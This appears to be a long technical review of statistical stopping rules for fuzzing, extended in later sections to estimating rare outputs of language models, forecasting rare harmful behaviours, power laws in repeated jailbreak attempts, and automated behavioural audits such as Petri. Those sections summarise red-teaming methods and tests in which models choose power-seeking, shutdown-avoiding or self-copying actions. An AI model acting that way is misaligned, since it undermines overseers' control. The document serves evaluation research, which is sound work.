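Böhme and Falk simulated larger numbers of machines by taking records of single-machine campaigns and dividing the times by the number of machines, so ten hours on one machine stand for one hour on ten. Their second law, that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, therefore follows directly from this division. The simulation also assumes that the machines share every useful input immediately. In a preliminary test, 32 greybox fuzzers that did not share their inputs scaled little better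 than 32 blackbox fuzzers.

The experiments are also more informative about new campaigns than about old ones. Many OSS-Fuzz projects supply starting files from which LibFuzzer soon found almost nothing new, so Böhme and Falk removed those files to leave room for discovery. The 90-day libxml2 campaign is the main exception. Its coverage rose along one straight line, then increased unexpectedly and followed a second one. Extending the first line would have predicted too few discoveries.

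### Did finds slow down in deployed systems?

People search widely used software for vulnerabilities over many years and with changing methods. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied vulnerabilities found in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They traced 140 vulnerabilities, identified between May 1998 and November 2005, to the versions that introduced them. The first version studied already contained 87 of these. Counting only those 87 matters because new code keeps adding vulnerabilities, which could hide a decline in discoveries of the old ones.

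Reports of old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Of seven reliability growth models, only the Musa-Okumoto curve fitted acceptably. On this curve, the rate fell from 0.051 reports a day to 0.024. If the curve continued, the rate would take another 14 years to halve again. Ozment and Schechter also report a model estimate that 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities had been found. That figure is hard to interpret because the Musa-Okumoto curve sets no finite limit on the total number of vulnerabilities.

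In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla used a public database to track vulnerability reports for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Regressions showed no significant trend for any of them. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He concluded that the data did not rule out a constant rate of discovery. If the rate is constant, finding and publishing vulnerabilities does little to reduce the number left for attackers to find.

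But the data were also consistent with a steep decline. FreeBSD had 39 reports in about three years. The fitted line falls from about five reports a quarter to about one, but the counts vary so much at random that the true trend could be flat. Rescorla's data on the age of vulnerabilities were also less precise than Ozment and Schechter's. He relied on the oldest version the database listed as affected, and finders often check only recent versions. Ozment and Schechter examined the source code's history instead.

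Neither study could measure how hard people were searching, so a falling number of reports may mean that fewer vulnerabilities remain or that fewer people are looking. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that in Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat, the number of people committing vulnerability fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This is a reason not to treat calendar time as a measure of effort, although it doesn't establish which caused the other.

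Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell from release to release in both systems. Part of this fall may only reflect the shorter time people have had to find vulnerabilities in recent releases. Code written for later releases was not consistently safer than older code.

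Few OpenBSD vulnerabilities came to light between November 2011 and May 2013, but release 5.6 later brought nine in new code and six more in inherited code. Half of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities existed for more than 477 days before a patch appeared, and a tenth existed for more than seven years, much longer than the eighteen-month lull.

### Years of fuzzing on changing programs

OSS-Fuzz provides a better record of effort because it logs the time of each run. According to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026), the service has helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs since 2016. In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), Shirai, Nourry and colleagues analyzed about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. Most projects have one session a day.

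In the first session, OSS-Fuzz found a bug in 36% of the projects. The share fell to 20% in the second session and to 4.9% in the 26th. After that it stayed close to a median of 2.19% for more than 2,200 sessions, with only a slight downward trend. At that rate, the fuzzer finds a bug in about eight of a project's sessions each year.

If the programs had stayed the same and discoveries had followed the logarithmic pattern, the discovery rate would have fallen nearly 90-fold between session 26 and the end of the record. New code probably explains most of the difference. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that recent changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz found. A project's discovery curve therefore reflects both the slow exhaustion of old bugs and the arrival of new ones, and it can keep rising steadily even if the fuzzer finds most new bugs quickly.

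Old bugs still matter because they can go undetected for months. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the median time from a bug's introduction to its repair was 324 days, although developers usually repaired it within about two days of detection. It also cites a build failure rate of about 9.4%. When a build fails, the fuzzer can't test the latest code, so a week without new bugs may only mean that the build is broken.

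Coverage over a project's lifetime is hard to interpret too. Across all projects, median coverage rose with the number of sessions, with a correlation of 0.96, but the median correlation within individual projects was 0.006. The overall rise may be partly due to changes in the sample, since only projects that joined early have thousands of sessions. In the encryption library Mbed TLS, the percentage covered fell steadily because the program grew while the number of executed lines stayed nearly constant.

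Shirai and colleagues also compared coverage before and after 5,465 bug reports. Coverage was unchanged in 20.5% of the sessions that found a bug and in 61.0% of those that did not. If about 2% of all sessions find a bug, these figures imply that roughly 5% of sessions with rising coverage find one, compared with under 1% of sessions with unchanged coverage. Flat coverage is therefore a useful sign that new bugs will be rare, but a tester who stopped whenever coverage was flat would have missed about a fifth of the bugs found.

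### Saturation belongs to the tool

A fuzzer can run out of bugs it is able to find while serious ones remain. One common reason is the harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to selected functions of the software under test. If the harness never calls a function or turns on an option, longer fuzzing won't expose the bugs that depend on it. Shirai and colleagues cite a study in which harness design caused 61.7% of the obstacles that stopped coverage from growing.

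In November 2024, Google's OSS-Fuzz team reported 26 vulnerabilities that it had found with harnesses written or improved by language models. The team thought that one of them, CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL, had probably existed for two decades and that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. Even if the discovery curve from those harnesses had been flat and the estimate of their discovery probability correct, the bug would still have been there.

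The same month, Google described a memory error that its language-model agent Big Sleep had found in SQLite before the affected code reached an official release. OSS-Fuzz's harness did not include the extension containing the bug. Google's researchers then ran AFL for 150 processor-hours on a version that did, without finding the bug. OSS-Fuzz would therefore have needed a better harness to find it, but even that might not have been enough.

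FFmpeg is an even harder case for coverage as a measure. OSS-Fuzz had reported more than 400 bugs in it by September 2024, according to *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024). In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in a line of FFmpeg that automated tests had executed five million times. By the rule of three, five million clean executions would limit the chance of failure per execution to about six in ten million for the inputs those tests produced. They are little evidence about an input that someone constructs after reading the code. The model also found a vulnerability in OpenBSD that was 27 years old, and had therefore gone unnoticed through nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied and for two decades afterwards.

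Security researchers knew about this problem long before language models. Christey (2006) argued in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity* that people should judge software by who had audited it, how thoroughly, and how complex its latest vulnerabilities were. His example was the mail program Sendmail, whose recent vulnerabilities were complex and not immediately obvious. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their cost law, one replied that a bug's difficulty is not fixed, because better feedback or a better way of altering inputs can make the bug orders of magnitude easier to find. The cost table above applies only as long as everyone uses the same fuzzer, and an attacker may use a different one.

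### Comparing the rules for stopping

#### A fixed time budget

The simplest rule is to choose the campaign's length in advance. Shirai and colleagues collect recommendations ranging from 30 minutes for routine fuzzing during development to at least 24 hours for a thorough campaign, while an industry report gives 30 days as the ideal. A 30-day campaign is 1,440 times as long as a 30-minute one, so in the example with 100 finds per tenfold increase, it would reveal about 316 more paths.

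A fixed budget does not adapt to what the campaign reveals about the program, so it wastes time on a program that yields nothing new after an hour and stops too soon on one like libxml2. Its advantage is that chance cannot affect when the campaign ends, so an ordinary confidence interval computed at the end remains valid as long as the fuzzer's sampling probabilities have not changed.

#### No new find for a set period

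Waiting for a quiet period adapts the campaign's length to the program, but it uses very little of the data. If the tester in the same example stops after three hours without a new path, the campaign will typically end at around hour 48. At that point the fuzzer is still finding almost one new path per hour on average, and the rate doesn't fall to one every three hours until hour 130.

The length of the campaign also depends on which species the stopping rule counts. If it counts crashes, a campaign on a program like libjpeg-turbo ends after the first waiting period, because there are no crashes to restart it. If it counts paths, discoveries in unimportant code can prolong the campaign for days.

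#### An estimated discovery probability below a threshold

In Lee and Böhme's blackbox tests, the better estimator's stopping time was typically off by about 17%, but no greybox estimator has been nearly as accurate.

The tester can also forecast when the campaign will reach the threshold. With f0 as the estimated number of undiscovered species, Böhme gives the expected discovery probability after k more tests as

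(f1/n) · [n·f0/(n·f0 + f1)]ᵏ⁺¹.

For the libjpeg-turbo campaign at 12 hours, this formula implies that the probability will fall from 7 in a million to 1 in a million after about 396 million more inputs, or a little over three days. But the estimate fell below 1 in a million within 12 hours because the number of singletons dropped rapidly. A tester could use this kind of forecast to plan machine time but should update it during the campaign.

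#### Saturation in functions that look vulnerable

Lipp and colleagues (2023) proposed predicting which functions are likely to contain vulnerabilities and stopping the campaign when coverage of those functions levels off, so that new coverage elsewhere does not prolong it. According to Kato and colleagues, this rule ended 24-hour campaigns 6 to 12 hours earlier and missed fewer than 0.5 bugs on average.

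Whether that is a good trade depends on what the machines do next. At five cents per processor-hour, stopping 12 hours early saves 60 cents, which would be too little to justify giving up even a small chance of finding a security bug. The rule makes more sense for an organization with thousands of programs to test, if it can find more bugs by using the saved hours on other programs. The rule also has the predictor's blind spots, since the predictor learns from known vulnerabilities.

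#### Expected finds per dollar

An organization with many programs can assign its machines to whichever program has the highest expected value for the next hour of fuzzing, without deciding when each one is finished. This follows from the same reasoning as the cost-based release rule. If discoveries grow logarithmically with time, the first hours on an untested program are usually worth far more than another month on an old one. One practitioner likewise concluded from Böhme and Falk's results that "fuzzing everything a little" is lucrative.

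Kato and colleagues simulated a version of this for OSS-Fuzz. Their system uses code changes and coverage to predict on which days developers introduced a vulnerability, then schedules extra fuzzing sessions for those days. They tested it on 15 projects with 968 reported vulnerabilities. Developers had introduced a vulnerability on only about 6% of the days it flagged. The table compares three of the five ways of deciding how many sessions to add.

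| Method | Extra sessions | Vulnerabilities found | Sessions per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | 11,084 | 121 | 92 |
| Median | 35,925 | 209 | 172 |
| Random | 188,985 | 278 | 680 |

The average number of sessions per vulnerability doesn't show where to stop, although Kato and colleagues favor the regression because its average is the lowest. Moving from the regression to the median method takes 24,841 more sessions and finds 88 more vulnerabilities, or 282 sessions for each. Moving from the median to the random method takes about 2,200 sessions for each additional vulnerability. If finding a vulnerability early is worth 500 sessions, the median method is the best of the three, even though its average is nearly twice that of the regression.

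In the simulation, each extra session counts as a normal day of fuzzing, and a vulnerability counts as found if there are at least as many extra sessions as the days OSS-Fuzz took to report it. That delay is a rough measure of difficulty, since some of it may come from broken builds or missing harnesses, which extra sessions would not fix.

Repairing bugs promptly can also reduce the machine time needed per find. Shape of Code (2023) notes that unrepaired bugs waste machine time because many fuzzers end a run whenever the program crashes. In Lipp and colleagues' data, eight fuzzers found 77 distinct mistakes in JasPer, with many repeat encounters.

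### Why frequent checking makes estimates too optimistic

An estimate that is right on average at any fixed time can still be too low when a campaign stops. The estimate varies randomly around the true value, so a tester who keeps checking it and stops when it first falls below a threshold is more likely to stop during a downward fluctuation than an upward one.

Suppose the threshold corresponds to five singletons, but the true discovery probability corresponds to an expected count of ten. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, a single check has a 6.7% chance of showing five or fewer. With ten independent checks, the chance that at least one shows five or fewer is 50%. Successive checks of one campaign share most of their data, so repeated checking still raises the chance, but by less than this.

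The effect is easy to calculate for quiet periods. Suppose a fuzzer finds one new path per hour on average and isn't slowing down at all. A three-hour window chosen in advance has a 5% chance of containing no find. If discoveries occur at a constant rate λ, the average wait until the first quiet period of length w is

(e^(λw) − 1)/λ.

If discoveries arrive at a rate of one per hour, the average wait for a three-hour quiet period is 19 hours. A tester who watches continuously will therefore stop within a day on average, even though the discovery rate has not changed. Requiring six quiet hours raises the average wait to about 17 days, so a longer quiet period protects much better against stopping too early.

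Repeated checking does not invalidate the rule of three when a campaign has had no crashes. The bound of 3/n then depends only on the number of inputs, so the tester knows in advance when the bound will reach the threshold. Repeated checking is a problem when an estimate can fluctuate or when the tester restarts the input count after each discovery.

#### Remedies

One remedy is to check less often and use a stricter standard each time. A tester might check after 1, 2, 4, 8 hours and so on, making ten checks in the first 512 hours. If each check uses an upper confidence limit with a 0.5% chance of error, the total risk of stopping wrongly over those ten checks is at most 5%, even if the checks are not independent.

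A second remedy is to use separate data for deciding when to stop and for justifying that decision. When the estimate falls below the threshold, the tester freezes the fuzzer's pool of inputs and its other settings, then runs a fresh test of fixed size. If 3 million new inputs reach no new code, the discovery probability of the frozen fuzzer is at most one in a million with 95% confidence. At 1,000 inputs per second, this test takes 50 minutes.

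If an input reaches new code, the tester can resume the campaign and try again later, but each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If the tester plans for up to ten attempts, each needs about 5.3 million clean inputs. If the number of attempts is open-ended, the tester can allow attempt j an error probability of 5% divided by j(j + 1), so that the probabilities never add up to more than 5%. The first attempt then needs 3.7 million clean inputs and the tenth needs 7.7 million.

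Freezing the fuzzer also removes adaptive bias from the final test, because all the test inputs then come from one distribution. The resulting limit applies only until the tester turns learning back on.

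## Experiments that estimate unseen or rare outputs of language models

Repeatedly sampling a language model with the same prompt is like running a frozen fuzzer, because there is no adaptive bias if the model, prompt and sampling settings stay the same. It is harder to decide whether two answers belong to the same species.

### Counting the theorems a model can name

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used their KnowSum method to estimate how many theorems and diseases a model could name beyond those it had already named. They sent each of nine models the same prompt 30,000 times, asking for 20 theorems each time. They counted a name only if Wikipedia or one of two mathematical reference sites confirmed it, and treated names that led to the same page as one species. For diseases, they asked for 50 names 3,000 times and checked the answers against a medical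 catalog.

Their estimator is a smoothed version of the series t·f1 − t²·f2 + t³·f3 − …, which predicts how many new species would turn up in t times as many further draws, where f_s is the number of species seen s times. It keeps only the first k terms and multiplies the f_s term by the chance of getting at least s heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(t + 1). This shrinks the huge weights that make the plain series useless beyond t = 1.

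To check the forecasts, Li and colleagues hid between half and three-quarters of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. Over 100 random splits, the predictions closely matched the actual numbers. This is good evidence for forecasts about one to three times as many further answers as were observed, but the published totals are for 100 times as many (t = 100).

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | All mathematical results named | Estimated total |
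|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 974 | 2,410 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 1,266 | 1,703 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,717 | 2,640 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 147 | 293 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 162 | 203 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 122 | 478 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues consider this plausible because GPT-4o learned from more text. The last two rows give reason to doubt the estimates. For DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini, the estimate for the wider category is smaller than the estimate for theorems, which is impossible because the wider category includes all the theorems as well as lemmas, laws, conjectures and so on. Similarly, the estimate for one Mistral model was 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds.

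Contradictions like these are not surprising at t = 100. Extrapolation is reliable only up to about log n times the sample, which is a factor of 13 for 600,000 names. With k = 8, the best choice for most models, each theorem seen exactly four times lowers the estimate by about 65. Three more such theorems, well within chance variation, would lower the total by nearly 200.

Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because the estimates stopped growing at around t = 80. But the formula levels off for any data, because its weights approach fixed values as t grows. With k = 2, for example, they approach 2 and −1, which gives the second jackknife. So the leveling is not evidence that a model has few theorems left to name.

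Even an accurate total would measure only what this prompt would eventually draw out of a model, not what the model knows, much as reachable coverage describes one fuzzer setup. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters is unlikely to know six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude probably repeats the same famous names more consistently. Clearer instructions, longer lists and more random sampling all raised both the count and the estimate.

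### One set of instructions, grouped two ways

Two theorem names can be identified as the same theorem if they lead to the same web page, but most things a model writes have no such reference. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, which studies how well one model can convey a criterion, such as "this joke ends with a surprise", to another in words. To find the best possible prompt for a task, they collected short instructions that could go into it, such as "no filler words", treated each instruction as a species, and estimated how many they had missed.

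For each of five benchmark tasks, a model proposed 60 instructions in each of three separate runs. Spangher and colleagues grouped each task's 180 instructions by word overlap, which is the number of words two instructions share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Two instructions counted as the same species if their overlap was at least a half in the fine grouping, or at least a quarter in the coarse grouping.

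With the fine grouping, nearly every instruction was a new species and the Good-Turing estimate stayed near 1, so the supply of new species looked unlimited. With the coarse grouping of the same instructions, the novelty rate fell as the sample grew, and Chao's estimate of the total number of species ranged from about 191 for a fact-checking task to about 550 for a test of following precise instructions. If all 180 instructions were different species, Chao's formula would instead give 180 + 180 × 179/2 = 16,290. Doubling the sample without any repeats would roughly quadruple that figure.

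Both thresholds can group instructions wrongly. "Avoid filler words" and "avoid technical words" share two of their four distinct words, so even the fine grouping can merge them, although they mean different things. The paraphrases "be concise" and "keep it short" share no words, so both groupings can keep them apart. Missed paraphrases make the novelty rate look too high, as Spangher and colleagues point out, while wrongly merged instructions make it look too low.

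The estimate also depends on which runs are included and which model proposes the instructions. For a task that requires combining facts from several articles, the coarse grouping gave an estimated total of 337. Leaving out one of the three runs gave estimates from 159 to 498, because instructions from the same run are not independent draws. When a more capable model proposed the instructions, the estimate rose to 1,061.

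Grouping doesn't always matter this much. In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked each model 1,000 times to invent a job it might like, or to describe a use for language models, and then grouped answers with similar meanings. For six of the nine models, the estimated share of ideas already seen stayed between 20% and 25% across a wide range of similarity thresholds. They did not check these estimates against further answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate.

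The number of missing species is also a poor guide to their importance. In four of the five tasks, instructions that appeared once improved the prompt more than those that appeared at least three times. Spangher and colleagues tried to predict the value of the missing instructions by extending a curve of the prompt's score. The forecasts for four to eight more instructions had a typical error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But later scores exceeded the curve's ceiling 27% of the time, whereas a 95% limit should be exceeded only 5% of the time. Requiring the ceiling to be at least as high as the best score so far largely fixed this for short-range forecasts. On five of six tasks, however, the ceiling then equaled that best score, so the missing instructions were estimated to have no value.

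One way to detect a language model's wrong answers is to ask it the same question about ten times and measure how much the meanings of its answers vary. Ten answers usually miss some of the meanings the model could produce, so the measured variety is too low. If all ten differ, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability of unseen meanings is 1, which implies that the meanings already seen have no probability, and the standard correction fails. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, instead look for a value of this probability that stays the same when they put it into the formula for its expected value. In simulations with known distributions, their estimates of variety were the most accurate overall for small samples. A variant came third among the methods they compared for detecting wrong answers.

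### New to the batch or new to the record

The estimates so far assume a sampler that doesn't change. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) mathematically analyzes a loop in which a model generates candidate discoveries, a verifier accepts some of them, and the model learns from those before generating the next batch.

They point out that the Good-Turing estimate for a batch gives the chance that the next output, valid or not, differs from everything in the current batch. Progress depends instead on the chance that the next output is valid and missing from the whole record. Suppose a batch of 1,000 outputs contains 100 singletons, of which 99 are already in the record from earlier batches and one is a valid discovery. The Good-Turing estimate is 10%, but the chance of another discovery is only about 0.1%. The reset estimator for greybox fuzzing has a similar flaw.

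The remedy is to count the valid outputs in the batch that are absent from the earlier record, then divide by the batch size. On average, the result equals the rate at which the model that produced the batch generates such outputs. The method requires a complete record and a reliable way to recognize valid outputs and repeats.

Verification becomes harder as discoveries become rarer. Suppose half of a model's outputs are invalid and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of those, which adds five false discoveries per 1,000 outputs. If only one output in 1,000 is a genuine discovery, false discoveries outnumber genuine ones five to one. If each false discovery is different, it also counts as a singleton and raises the Good-Turing estimate. In this example, the estimate would stay at 0.5% or more even after the model had produced every genuine discovery.

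Training a model on its early successes can also stop it from ever finding others. Suppose an undiscovered item would appear 0.1 times on average in the next batch, and this number halves with every round of training. The item would then appear 0.2 times on average across all future batches, so it has at least an 80% chance of never appearing. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that pulling the model back toward a fixed starting distribution after each round prevents this for any item that distribution can produce.

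*NOVA* also derives that if the jth most common item has a probability proportional to 1/j^α, with α above 1, the number of outputs needed for D discoveries grows in proportion to D^α. With α = 2, twice as many discoveries take four times as many outputs. This growth is slower than the exponential growth in effort that Böhme and Falk found for fuzzing, but *NOVA* assumes the probability distribution instead of measuring it.

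None of these studies counts failures. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have applied species-richness estimators or capture-recapture to failures found by red teaming, in which people or models deliberately try to make a language model misbehave. KnowSum's held-out test suggests that short forecasts could work when the sampler is fixed and each species is clearly defined, but red teaming often meets neither condition.

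### Estimating the probability of one rare output

More research addresses the narrower question of how often a model produces one particular output that the tester can already describe. If the probability is one in a billion, simple sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate the probability that a random input would make a given token (a word or part of a word) a model's top choice. Their models had one, two or four layers, which was tiny even at the time. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each of eight kinds. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

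Importance-sampling methods favor inputs that are likely to trigger the rare token, then weight each hit to correct for this. If a triggering input is 10,000 times as likely under the altered distribution as under the original, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a hit. Another method records the model's internal state just before it chooses a token, splits each recorded state into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 runs, this yields 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. Both approaches beat simple sampling, and importance sampling was generally the better of the two.

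Importance sampling still has to find an input that triggers the token. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that it often fails for the rarest tokens and returns zero. Estimates from the recombined states tend to be too high, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Parulekar and Liu also object that the 2024 comparison adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have.

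Their own method breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, replaces the rest with altered copies of the ones it kept, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the states pass each of six successive thresholds, the estimated probability is one in a million. The altered copies have to follow a distribution fitted to real states, so a poor fit biases the estimate.

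The best method depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. When the two counted about equally, the new method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. In fuzzing, testers face the same choice between Good-Turing and Lee and Böhme's estimator.

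These experiments have so far covered only single tokens in very small models, and some of the methods need access to the model's internal states. An unwanted behavior that appears only over a long conversation is much harder to define in terms of single tokens.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a signal that is available before the first failure, just as new paths are available in a fuzzing campaign before the first crash. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that doesn't provoke a behavior in one try may still provoke it in one answer out of 10,000. They call this rate the query's elicitation probability and use it to forecast how likely the most dangerous query in a much larger set is to provoke the behavior.

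The forecast takes four steps:

1. Collect m test queries and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries, set the share to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

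The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as record floods. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share falls almost linearly at the upper end, so −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the following invented example, that factor is two and the tester has 1,000 test queries.

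| Query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. The forecast for 100,000 queries is that the worst one would produce a failure about once in ten tries.

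#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested this with model-written requests for 19 kinds of harmful instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, which is 10 to 900 times as many. They tested two Claude models, since superseded, and the versions of those models before safety training. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, as were 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

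The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that fell within a factor of ten, the rest were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, had a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

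Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact text, which a model can calculate in a single pass without generating answers. In a smaller test that was closer to practice, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and checked them for a key term. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. But with 100 answers per query, a probability far below 1% is usually measured as zero, so the test provides little evidence about very rare behaviors. It also takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 test queries require at least 100,000 answers.

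Jones and colleagues also looked at behavior that nobody was trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The model then chose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no test prompt had made that action more likely than not, the forecasts were again off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

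A deployment can be risky even if each query carries little risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 86%. Forecasts of this combined risk based on 1,000 test queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

#### What the upper tail cannot reveal

The method assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who change their approach after each refusal break this assumption, and ordinary users who find new uses for a model might break it too.

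The ten highest scores also have to come from the same kind of query as the future worst case. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a secret phrase, the scores of queries without the phrase carry no information about that misbehavior, because those queries are not near misses. Magic numbers cause the same problem in fuzzing.

Jones and colleagues give no margins of error for their forecasts and tested them only up to about three orders of magnitude. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but checking this would require generating that many. When they used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write attack queries, the choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. It was right 79% of the time when the outcomes differed by a factor of more than 100. The forecasts used for these choices tended to be too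 high, especially at longer ranges.

### Why repeated attempts can follow a power law

Jones and colleagues vary the query and look for the most dangerous one, but an attacker can also repeat the same harmful request many times. Two earlier studies, one of mathematics problems and one of attacks on models' safety training, found that the average success rate over k attempts follows a power law. This means that once most tasks have been solved, the share still unsolved falls in proportion to 1/kᵇ for some constant b.

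In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked why repeated attempts produce a power law across many tasks but not on a single task. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. They confirmed this for individual tasks, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests.

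The power law comes from averaging over requests of unequal difficulty. If every request succeeds with probability 1% per attempt, about 0.004% of requests are still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly between 0 and 2%, the average is the same, but 5% of requests are still unsolved after 1,000 attempts because some have probabilities very close to zero. After 10,000 attempts, 0.5% remain, so making ten times as many attempts reduces the unsolved share only tenfold.

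Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The even spread corresponds to b = 1. With b = ½, very hard tasks are more common, and cutting the unsolved share tenfold takes 100 times as many attempts. The expected number of undiscovered species is calculated the same way.

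An exception in the data supports this explanation: attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law would predict. All 159 requests succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so the group of very hard cases that produces a power law was missing.

Schaeffer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to forecasting. They fit a distribution to the tasks' individual success rates and calculate the exponent from it, instead of fitting a line to the average success rate. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about ten times smaller than the line fit's, and it needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute to reach the same accuracy.

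When a request has failed 10,000 times, a tester can't tell whether its probability of success is one in 100,000, one in a billion or zero. The fitted distribution's estimates for such requests therefore rest on an assumption. If some requests can never succeed, the unsolved share eventually stops falling, even if a power law fit the earlier data well.

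## Applying the estimators to an automated behavioral audit

In the experiments on rare outputs, a model answers fixed questions. In an automated behavioral audit, another model improvises the questions, and a judge model interprets the answers. The formulas for undiscovered species still require a list of distinct species and a count of how often each one appeared. Current audit tools don't directly provide these.

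### How Petri and Bloom work

Anthropic released the open-source auditing tool Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the third version, it handed development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI developer.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the procedure using a seed instruction about a user near the start of a manic episode. The auditing agent plays this user and tries to get the target model to support destructive plans. It writes a system prompt for the target, invents any tools the scenario needs, and sends an opening message. The user has been awake for two days and wants to empty their savings that night and drive to Nevada. After each answer, the agent chooses what to send next, including made-up results for any tool the target calls.

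The agent can also roll the conversation back. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the agent can return to an earlier point, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. Only the agent remembers the abandoned branch. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* gives a default limit of 30 turns per conversation. The judge then reads all the branches and gives scores from 1 to 10 on more than 35 dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy. Some dimensions rate the audit itself, for example whether the agent failed to carry out a valid scenario.

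Petri's users choose seed instructions from its library or write their own. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a companion tool, Bloom, that generates seed instructions and judging dimensions from a description of a behavior, such as "self-preservation", then runs the conversations with Petri's components. Different descriptions and settings produce different tests, so Meridian Labs asks people to cite the full configuration with any result.

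### How large audits are, and what ends them

In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditing agents each used 181 seed instructions once, giving 362 conversations per target model, and three judges scored every conversation. Anthropic's in-house audits are larger. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, scored on roughly 30 dimensions.

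Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that for the alignment assessment as a whole, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of targeted conversations and experts read hundreds of transcripts. Mowshowitz's section-by-section review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), indicates that the card for version 5.2, published in November, again includes an automated behavioral audit.

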